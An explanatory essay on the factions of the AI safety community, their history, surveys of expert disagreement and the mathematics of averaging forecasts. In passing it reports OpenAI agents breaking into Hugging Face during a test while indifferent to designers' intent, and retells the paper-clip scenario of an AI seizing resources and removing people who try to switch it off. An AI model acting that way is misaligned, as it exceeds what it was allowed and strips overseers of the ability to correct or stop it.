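# Factions in the AI safety community and whether their diversity improves collective judgement

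## The four groups and where they came from

The AI safety community is a loose network of people who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and who work to prevent one. It grew out of a 1990s internet mailing list and now includes people at charities, university institutes, government offices and the largest AI companies. Its members disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it, and these disagreements have split them into factions. Each faction is a loose group that shares a view of the danger, a strategy and a social circle.

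Three factions make up most of the community. Lab safety researchers try to make AI systems safe from inside the companies that build the most capable ones. Halt advocates want everyone to stop building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in practically all cognitive work. Governance specialists work on laws, standards, audits and treaties. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI faster and governments to regulate it little, oppose all three. Some people belong to two groups at once or switch groups during their careers, and Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, cautions that a person's group doesn't reliably predict their exact beliefs. Justen wrote for journalists new to the subject, and he discloses that his employer takes money from one of the largest funders of AI safety.

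Many members give a catastrophe probability, called "p(doom)" in conversation, which is their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The number means very little without a specific event and date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 percent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in The New York Times, opens with an anecdote in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent halt advocate, told a journalist that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing the journalist. Elon Musk's figure of 10 to 20 percent is for AI "going bad", in the wording of The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

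Hubinger gave a deadline for his estimate, while Yudkowsky gave none and Musk didn't specify which disaster he meant. A difference in deadlines alone can produce a wide gap between estimates. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 percent risk within ten years would grow to 41 percent within fifty. Yudkowsky also seems to assume that somebody builds the technology, and he would presumably give a lower figure if the world stopped developing it.

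### What each group believes and does

Lab safety researchers usually work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They believe the danger is real and think technical work can reduce it, but only if the people doing that work have access to the newest models. They train models to behave as people intend (the field calls this alignment), look inside them for signs of deception and test them for dangerous abilities. Hubinger is one of these researchers, and Paul Christiano was another before he joined a US government standards office. Christiano helped devise the now standard method of training a model on human judgements of its answers.

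These researchers work for companies that are advancing the technology. According to Justen, supporters of this approach argue that only a company at the frontier can test safety techniques on the most advanced systems. They also argue that when such a company commits to a safeguard, its rivals come under pressure to follow, and that its staff will see trouble early enough to alert governments. Some employees have written openly about their doubts about this argument. Prospect quotes the researcher Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives".

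Halt advocates think the odds are so bad that no safety team can make the project acceptable. Their oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Yudkowsky founded it, and in 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument starts from the difference between what a system can understand and what it pursues. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) retells the standard illustration, in which an AI ordered to make paper clips keeps finding ways to make more, takes the resources people need and gets rid of the people who try to switch it off.

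Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, saw something similar in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. He told Brumfiel that the agents understood that nobody had meant them to solve the task that way and "just did not seem to care". This is fair evidence that they were indifferent to what their designers wanted. Lab safety researchers and halt advocates disagree about whether better training would fix that indifference, and one break-in does not settle the question.

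Most halt advocates work for small non-profits and address the public and governments through books, open letters and proposals for a treaty. Their demands vary considerably. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky answered in *TIME* that a pause was too little and that all development of such systems should stop.

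Governance specialists argue that companies in a race gain from speed while others bear much of the harm from an accident, so someone outside the companies has to set the rules. They draft bills, write technical standards, design audits and push for export controls on advanced chips. They work at think tanks, universities, foundations and government bodies, including the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Christiano joined. Members of this faction need to agree less about the danger than members of the others do. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent can want the same audit as someone who puts it at 50 percent.

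Accelerationists regard extinction by AI as a fantasy and delay as the real harm, because it postpones the cures and growth they expect from the technology. Justen also records fears among them that governments will use AI rules as a means of control, and that big firms such as Anthropic talk about safety to get rules that small firms cannot afford to follow. Most prominent accelerationists invest in technology companies or run them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have a venture capital firm named after them, David Sacks was President Trump's adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang heads the chip maker Nvidia. They argue on X and spend money on elections. Andreessen, Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, founded the political fund Leading the Future, according to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue's (2026) guide for NPR, published by Texas Public Radio.

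Most accelerationists do not count themselves part of the safety community, which Sacks calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", but they still matter to the quality of its judgement. Everyone inside the community accepts that an AI catastrophe is a real possibility. If that premise is badly wrong, all three inner factions are wrong together and could argue for years without noticing. Accelerationists have a motive to look for the flaw that insiders lack. Their independence is limited, since many of them grow rich on the technology's success, but their objections can still be sound. As opponents of the safety community, they also stand to gain if it quarrels in public.

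Some of them also come from the same community. Brockman reportedly organised a reading group for LessWrong, the online forum where much of the safety community formed, years before he helped found a fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation.

### From a mailing list to rival companies

The groups' shared history goes back further, to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would lift the biological and political limits on human life. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager around 1995. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were also on the list. Yudkowsky is now the leading advocate of a halt, but he started as an accelerationist. In a passage from about 1998 that Justen reprints, he declared that the "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, as fast as possible.

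Eliezer Yudkowsky became worried when he tried to work out the details of a "friendly" AI, one that would reliably act for people's good. He published a technical plan for one in 2001 but never found a version that satisfied him. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, later became MIRI. His blog grew into LessWrong, whose users call themselves rationalists and discuss clear thinking, cognitive biases and the risk from AI.

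By then the same circle had begun to help start companies. At a party after a conference in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who made the first large investment in DeepMind within weeks. Google bought the company in 2014. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly because its backers, including Musk, did not trust Google with the technology.

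Seven senior people then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has described two beliefs that set the group apart. He told Fortune (2023) that they believed models would keep improving almost without end as developers put more computing power into them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they also believed the builders of such a consequential technology had to get it right, especially because the systems are statistical and hard to predict.

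OpenAI's founders pointed to the danger of Google, and Anthropic's founders pointed to the danger of OpenAI. Many halt advocates see this sequence as proof that fear of AI has sped up its development. Amodei's side answers that others would go ahead anyway, with less care. Nobody can know how the 2010s would have gone without DeepMind's first investor, and each camp has settled on the version of events that suits its strategy.

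Effective altruism, which supplied money and recruits to AI safety, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given sum of money or career. AFP's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement's central idea to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not lessen the duty to save a life. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities achieve the most. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income.

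AI became a concern because of an argument about the number of people who could live in the future. If future people count morally, an event that kills everyone also prevents all the lives that would have followed, so making it even slightly less likely would do a great deal of good. Karnofsky resisted at first and published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but he changed his mind over the following years. In 2016 his foundation, Open Philanthropy, made AI risk an official focus. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, spends mainly the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has since directed more than $530 million to the cause, by Justen's count.

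The policy institutes developed over the same period. The Centre for the Governance of AI began in 2018 at the institute that Bostrom ran in Oxford, and Georgetown opened its center a year later. Governments became involved after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, starting with Britain, which set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Some researchers already working in Washington did not welcome the newcomers. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a reposted article of unclear origin, some of them complain that effective altruism's wealthy backers draw attention away from bias and privacy, and that safety rules would protect leading firms from competition. Accelerationists also make the second complaint.

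ChatGPT also spread the worry well beyond LessWrong and its funders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, gave public warnings in 2023, and the concerns grew to include job losses and concentrated power. Those who objected already had a label, "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name, a play on effective altruism, had appeared on Twitter in late 2022, and an anonymous account named BasedBeffJezos made it popular. Its founding doctrine, which borrows from physics, holds that the universe tends towards civilisations that capture and use more energy, that AI is the next stage of that process, and that people do right to help it along. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, adopted the optimism but dropped most of the physics. Fewer people use the label now than at its peak in 2024, but the "tech right" still promotes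 its programme and adds rivalry with China to the case for developing AI quickly.

### Two groups outside the quarrel

AI ethics researchers and the "AI as normal technology" school both think the dispute over extinction is about the wrong thing. AI ethics researchers study harms that already occur, such as facial recognition that works worse for some races, bias in sentencing tools and the exploitation of low-paid data workers. Their best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls the safety community's central fear "so-called 'existential risks'". The normal technology school takes its name from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who expect AI to change the world as electricity did and see no reason to treat it as a new species. NPR counts this school as a faction, but Justen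 does not, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. Both groups, like the accelerationists, doubt the premise that the safety community shares, but their dissent is a more useful check than the accelerationists' because they don't stand to make a fortune from faster development.

### One executive under three labels

In September 2026, after Coxon resigned and Amodei publicly called for slower development, several newsrooms published guides to the factions but classified Amodei differently.

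AFP lists Amodei among "the doomers", together with Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky, and Africanews kept the heading in its copy. This puts the head of a leading AI company in the same camp as Yudkowsky, who would close it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) did ask the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. But he also wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly separates his proposal from a moratorium. He has long rejected the word "doomer". "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later, in The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), he still insisted that he talks about benefits as much as risks.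 AFP also says, wrongly, that Amodei left OpenAI because the company took neither the potential nor the dangers of AI seriously enough. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted how much models would improve with scale.

NPR's guide, as published by Texas Public Radio, lists Amodei among the effective altruists, though it says only that people consider him aligned with the movement. He says he is not part of it, AFP reported in October, though his personal and professional circle overlaps with it heavily. The guide also places Yudkowsky in the movement, but he belongs to the rationalists, a neighbouring community with many of the same members. NPR says that altruists fund the work while "safetyists" research and campaign, yet Yudkowsky, whom it counts as an altruist, is a researcher and campaigner. The guide's description of MIRI as a place for mathematical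 approaches to safety was right ten years ago, but since 2024 the institute has put most of its effort into public persuasion and policy.

The New York Times grouped people by what they want done. Amodei is the only executive under "Slow down". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk are under "Shifted" and Hassabis is under "In the middle", although all three backed Amodei's call within days. The syndicated version covers only executives and politicians, so it omits MIRI, and a reader could mistake Amodei's position for the far end of the debate. "Regulate" includes both Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the Senate's Republican leader John Thune, who favours a "light touch".

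Mistakes aside, the guides differ because each sorts people by a different feature of a faction. AFP used how alarmed a person sounds, NPR used social circle, and the *Times* used strategy. Sacks and Andreessen are each classified the same way under all three, but Amodei is not, because he is alarmed, moves among effective altruists, and builds the technology while asking for rules on it. Of the four groups, he is closest to the lab safety researchers, though he shares much of the governance specialists' programme. The number of factions is therefore a poor measure of how varied the community's beliefs are, since people with the same label may disagree about the danger while people with different labels agree.

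People also use the labels to attack opponents. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort by the president's supporters to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". Amodei had himself told readers to avoid "doomerism" in an essay that January, meaning a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Zvi, who is more worried than Amodei, called parts of that description a straw man in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. The labels also go out of date quickly. In 2023 Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, divided the field into doomsayers, reformers (the AI ethics researchers) and warriors, who spoke of national security and competition. Altman was then among the warriors, and accelerationists had no separate category.

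### Accuracy and influence

A community this divided raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is how accurate it is collectively, meaning how close its combined judgement comes to the truth about the probability of a catastrophe by a given date, which research will work and which law would help. Collective accuracy differs from the accuracy of the members because mistakes in different directions can offset each other. Mediocre judges can therefore do well as a group, and even excellent judges can fail if they all make the same mistake.

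The other question is how far the community gets companies, governments and the public to act on what it believes. This influence depends on money, numbers and allies, and perhaps on whether outsiders hear one clear request or several conflicting ones.

Agreement can help the factions influence policy but make their mistakes harder to find. If they all asked only for a moratorium, legislators would know what the experts wanted. But a member who found evidence that a moratorium would backfire would have good reason to keep quiet, and the community would be slow to learn of its error. Open dispute has the opposite effect. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found readings of Amodei's September essay that ranged from a marketing ploy before a stock market listing to a half-measure when only a full stop would be enough. Such a dispute may teach the participants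 a good deal about what a slowdown would achieve, but it also gives hesitant senators a reason to wait.

Evidence about accuracy comes from forecasting tournaments and studies of how groups of scientists reach agreement, while evidence about influence comes from the history of protest movements. Evidence that a movement lost votes because of splits doesn't show whether the movement was right.

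## How deep the divisions run

The same disputes could arise in a community split into separate clusters, with few people in between, or in one spread along a continuum, where the factions are names for parts of it. Clusters are the greater threat to collective accuracy, because people in a tight cluster usually learned their arguments from one another and are likely to share the same mistakes. On a continuum, more people are close enough to both sides to explain each side's arguments to the other.

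Correlated beliefs alone do not show that people form distinct clusters. Tall people tend to be heavier, but people do not divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light type. To show that clusters exist, a researcher would have to find few people with intermediate or mixed views, few collaborations between the groups and few people who move from one group to another over time. Each existing study covers part of this evidence.

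### What AI experts in general believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of existential risk differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included doctoral students, a few LinkedIn contacts and members of the ERA:AI Fellowship, a Cambridge programme that funded the research and supplied most of the safety researchers. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

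Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements. Several of the statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents also said when humanity should build AGI. Field found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two views. The "controllable tool" view holds that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. People with this view wanted AGI sooner. The "uncontrollable agent" view holds that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

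Field found clusters of beliefs but did not show that the respondents themselves form two groups. Field linked two answers whenever their correlation reached 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Some 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77 percent (78 in the paper's abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements, although Field assigns the statements to opposite views. These respondents were not inconsistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but they are hard to place in either camp.

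The spread of the answers supports the same conclusion. When respondents were asked whether the risks are overstated, the standard deviation was 1.2 points on the five-point scale. It would have been 2 if they had split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", and 1.4 if they had spread evenly over all five answers. That rules out two extreme blocs, though there could still be two milder ones, at "agree" and "disagree".

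Field's other main finding is about how well the experts knew instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The paper clip story is an example. According to the results section, 21 percent of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. So at least 37 percent had heard of it, and probably more, although the abstract's figure is 21 percent.

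Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it could just as well be that worried people are more likely to read the research. Field's own experiment gives some support to this second explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story, and then rated the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, whichever text they had read. However, reading one excerpt is much less exposure than knowing a literature, and only 87 people got past this stage.

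The sharpest contrast in the survey is between safety researchers and everyone else. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3 out of 5 and academics 2.9. But every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of those who answered had come through one fellowship, so the survey is weak evidence that safety researchers in general hold similar views. It also has no separate category for halt advocates or governance specialists, so it can't show how far apart the community's factions are.

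Experts sound more divided when they argue in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. By comparison, a third of the conclusions about AI companions and human relationships were neutral. The small number of neutral conclusions on existential risk looks like clustering, but guests on a popular podcast are an unusual sample. Hosts have reason to invite people with strong opinions, who in turn have reason to state them strongly. Someone who follows the debate only through such interviews would probably overestimate how divided experts are.

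### Disagreement inside the safety field

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. The interviewer asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one and what mistakes the community had made. The interviews are now dated, but they revealed more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected.

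Seven of the 17 interviewees thought the first human-level AI would resemble the large language models of the day, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted, at least partly, the usual story of a misaligned AI that takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Some stressed slower dangers, such as extreme inequality and the decay of human institutions. David Krueger, an AI researcher, found it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to having AI out of control in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. The counts are minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone and people may have held views they did not mention.

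Respondents disagreed most about past mistakes. Some thought the community had contributed to a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and some thought it had harmed itself by campaigning for an unhelpful pause. Others complained of too much theory, too little independent thought, insularity or the long neglect of policy. Advocates of a halt often make the complaint about the companies, but the interviewer approached several staff at MIRI, which advocates one, and none was available. Without MIRI, the sample understates the range of opinion, and everyone in it already took existential risk seriously to some degree.

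Even so, the 17 did not divide into two blocs. The interviewer found no consensus on the mistakes, and the emphasis differed from person to person. Adam Gleave called it an open question whether a reasonably careful AI company would be enough to prevent a takeover. The community calls such a question a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Lab safety researchers have staked their careers on the belief that such a company would be enough, which the halt movement rejects, and Gleave's uncertainty puts him between the two groups.

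### Who works with whom

Co-authorship records do not depend on what people say they believe. The best figures cover the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. A paper with only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Roytburg and Miller then classified authors by their combined papers and mapped the links between co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

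Links between authors from the same field made up 83.1 percent of the total. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent, so chance does not explain the separation.

The headline figure of 83.1 percent nevertheless exaggerates the division, because it doesn't treat mixed authors as a separate group, although they made up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller give separate percentages for safety (73.5) and ethics (68.2), and these produce the overall figure only if the calculation contains just those two groups. They must have left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to a side.

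The division also looks milder by their measure of distance, which is how often two researchers can be linked through at most five steps from co-author to co-author. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could be linked this way in 16.9 percent of cases, less than the 21.5 percent expected if the labels meant nothing. But the figure for two ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0 percent, while for two safety researchers it was 23.6 percent.

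This literature as a whole seems to depend on a few prolific authors. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields fragile because it depends on such authors, and the top 1 percent of authors do lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 53 percent. When they removed prolific authors, the shuffled network also lost its main connectors about as fast as the real one.

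Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, argue that the ethics and safety communities have more in common than their quarrels suggest. Both believe that technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, support many of the same rules, and fear that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later. Bristow and colleagues think the conflict stems partly from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. The safety side thinks such AI will become possible if progress continues, while the ethics side thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also find a difference in values, with safety researchers tending to count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics researchers attending first to the people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

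On other questions, such as whether open-source models are dangerous or whether anyone can steer the course of technology, many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues base this on essays, press reports and social media, so they can show that mixed views exist but not how common they are. In the co-authorship network, 51 percent of authors are mixed, which suggests that mixed interests, at least, are common.

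The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles imply. Co-authorship is a measure of who works together, and people may write separate papers because they work in different departments and attend different conferences. Roytburg and Miller themselves conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their figures are also of little use for studying the factions within AI safety. Their list of ethics keywords includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so many governance specialists would count as ethics researchers.

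### Public statements as measurements

A public statement divides people into those who sign it and those who don't, even if their opinions form a continuum. The wording determines where the division falls, and three statements since 2023 have put it in different places.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, collected more than 30,000 signatures, according to Bristow and colleagues. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Elon Musk signed it, yet he also founded an AI company, xAI, which suggests that a signature is a poor guide to behaviour. Refusals to sign are no easier to interpret, since Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, many in the industry thought it asked for too much, and ethics researchers objected that it dwelt on speculative risks while companies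 were already doing harm. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the letter as a sign of common ground between safety and ethics, but this fits badly with those objections.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it, and so did people who want to stop all three. Signing it meant accepting the community's basic premise, on which the inner factions agree, but committed nobody to any action.

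The superintelligence statement of October 2025 went much further than the 2023 statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely and the public wants it. Max Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. The executives who signed in 2023 had not necessarily changed their minds about the danger, since they had endorsed making it a priority but not any specific remedy.

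People also declined to sign for largely unrelated reasons. In the online discussion that followed, someone who appeared to work at OpenAI objected that nobody had agreed on a definition of superintelligence and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. A signatory of the 2023 statement accepted the condition about safety but rejected the one about public support, arguing that the public had once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. Tegmark also knew of at least one company employee who agreed with the superintelligence statement but feared for his career. Counting every missing signature as support for a race would put all these people in one camp.

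### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided the community into Camp A, "Race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, "Don't race to superintelligence". He wrote that people in Camp A consider superintelligence inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B think the race itself is dangerous because it could end in extinction, tyranny or the loss of human control. He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for new medicines. He wanted politicians to pay attention to this disagreement instead of asking whether a person was for or against AI.

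Some LessWrong commenters objected to the title. One agreed that the distinction was important but worried that asking people to pick a side would make the groups more real and leave less room for nuanced views. The same commenter pointed out that Camp B contains both people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. Others replied that both would ask for a moratorium today and could settle the rest later. But someone who hopes to build superintelligence eventually would reject measures that made it permanently impossible.

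Several readers saw merit in both camps. One thought the race should stop but would be extremely hard to stop, and asked for plans that could work despite the forces driving it. Another supported a ban but worked on making AI safe in case the ban never came. A critic replied, citing only personal impressions, that almost nobody who claims to back both strategies really does, and that such people support the race in practice. But sincerely mixed views are probably common, judging by Field's respondents and the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*.

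Tegmark's defenders said that polite vagueness was hiding a real disagreement. One called the old unity a "conflationary alliance", which survives only because its members use the same words for different aims. They argued that preventing superintelligence and building it carefully are different goals, and that a movement that pretends otherwise will end up helping one of them by accident.

Events since then support both sides of this exchange. People still disagree over whether to slow down or stop. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Krueger dismissed regulation as insufficient and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium", while Amodei wanted development to slow but continue. But positions on both sides have shifted considerably. According to The New York Times, Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025 and backed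 a slower pace in September 2026. Amodei has repeatedly asked for government regulation, which one would not expect from Tegmark's description of Camp A. The disagreement over whether anyone should build superintelligence under present conditions is real and useful to name. But dividing people into two camps describes them poorly, because so many hold parts of both positions or change position within a few years.

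Asking people which side they are on may harden the groups, but nobody seems to have measured this in AI safety. Bristow and colleagues cite research on political conflict which found that sorting people into exclusive groups makes destructive conflict more likely and leaves fewer members who can credibly say that the other side has a point. The risk is reason enough to name the specific question in dispute and avoid referring to camps.

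### Facts, strategy and values

Disputes about facts, including forecasts and claims about cause and effect, can have right answers, so later events can show who was closer. Koçak and colleagues estimated how much of the argument over existential risk is factual in this sense. They paired every optimistic argument on the podcast with every pessimistic one and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 percent of the roots, forecasts 25.7 percent, current facts 19.0 percent and values 11.1 percent. Nearly all the rest concerned definitions.

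One example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who dismisses the danger from AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers superintelligence impossible to control. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The percentages are rough because language models extracted the premises and classified the disagreements, though two human coders checked the extraction for thirty speakers. Speakers also left 42.5 percent of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some. Most importantly, the study compares people who fear a catastrophe with people who do not, and strategy and values probably account for more of the disagreement among those who accept the danger.

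The community's factual disputes include how soon superintelligence could arrive, how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it, whether training can give a system reliable goals, and how probable a catastrophe is by a given date. Forecasts on all of these questions can be scored in principle, but a forecast about the year 2100 cannot be scored soon enough to help anyone now, and a correct forecast of extinction would leave no one to score it. In practice, forecasting panels have to rely on nearer events.

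Disputes about strategy are partly factual. The choice between working inside an AI company, campaigning for a halt and writing regulations depends in part on whether rivals would slow down if one company did, whether China would accept comparable limits, and whether a ban would push research into secret laboratories. Answers to these questions are conditional forecasts, which can be scored only if the condition comes true. If no government ever bans superintelligence, nobody will learn whether a ban would have led to secrecy. A community can therefore keep a bad strategy for a long time without any clear sign that it has misjudged the alternative.

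The strategic disputes also depend on values. Suppose two people agree that a careful company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that a careless rival, if left in the lead, has a 15 percent chance. One may join the careful company because 10 is less than 15. The other may refuse, believing that no company has the right to impose a 10 percent risk on people who never agreed to it. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, nor would they settle whether humanity should build a superintelligence that is safe but unpopular, or how to weigh the victims of today's AI against future generations.

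## What happens to errors when judgements are averaged

When a group answers a factual question, the average answer can be closer to the truth than most of the individual answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging cannot settle disputes about values, but many of the factions' disputes are about facts. A short piece of algebra gives the exact size of the benefit from averaging. People often cite it as proof that diverse groups judge better, but it proves a narrower claim.

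### The averaging identity

Suppose four people forecast a company's percentage sales growth for next year. Their forecasts are 20, 30, 40 and 70, and the true figure is 60. The average forecast is 40, which misses by 20. Statisticians usually square such misses so that large ones count for more, so the average forecast has a squared error of 400. The individual forecasts miss by 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the squares of these misses average 750, much more than the average forecast's 400.

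The difference of 350 is exactly the variance of the forecasts, meaning the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's mean. The same is true of any set of numbers. Call one person's forecast x, the mean of all the forecasts m and the truth t. The person's error has two parts, x − t = (x − m) + (m − t), and squaring it gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Averaged over everyone, the middle term disappears, because the distances above and below the mean add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the mean, or, rearranged:

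squared error of the average = average squared error − variance.

Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the diversity prediction theorem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) shows that it also covers yes-or-no questions, where each forecast is a probability and the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

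The minus sign in front of the variance makes it tempting to conclude that more variety means less error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) both mention this reading, and it is wrong. Nobody can raise the variance and hold the average error fixed, because both come from the same forecasts. In the example, a different fourth forecast changes everything at once:

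| Fourth forecast | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 750 | 350 | 400 |
| 30 | 30 | 950 | 50 | 900 |
| −10 | 20 | 1,950 | 350 | 1,600 |

The other three forecasts average 30, so forecasts of 70 and −10 are both 40 points away from that average and produce the same variance. But the group's squared error is four times as large with the forecast of −10 as with the forecast of 70. A dissenter improves this average only if they pull it toward the truth and not too far past it.

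The identity also compares the group with a somewhat artificial benchmark, the members' average squared error. *Wisdom of crowds* stresses that it guarantees only that the group's squared error is no larger than this. If three people had forecast 50 and one −10 when the true value was 60, the average forecast would have been 35, which misses by 25. Its squared error of 625 is well below the members' average of 1,300, but the −10 forecast inflates that average. The other three members missed by only 10, so a member picked at random would usually have been closer than the average forecast.

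Part of the gain from averaging comes from squaring the errors. If errors are measured as plain distances, the original four forecasts miss by 25 on average and their mean misses by 20, so averaging still helps. But if the fourth forecast is 30, all four are below the truth, and the average miss and the miss of the mean are both 30, so averaging no longer helps. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), averaging beats picking a forecast at random under any strictly convex measure of error, which roughly means one where each further point of error adds a larger penalty than the last.

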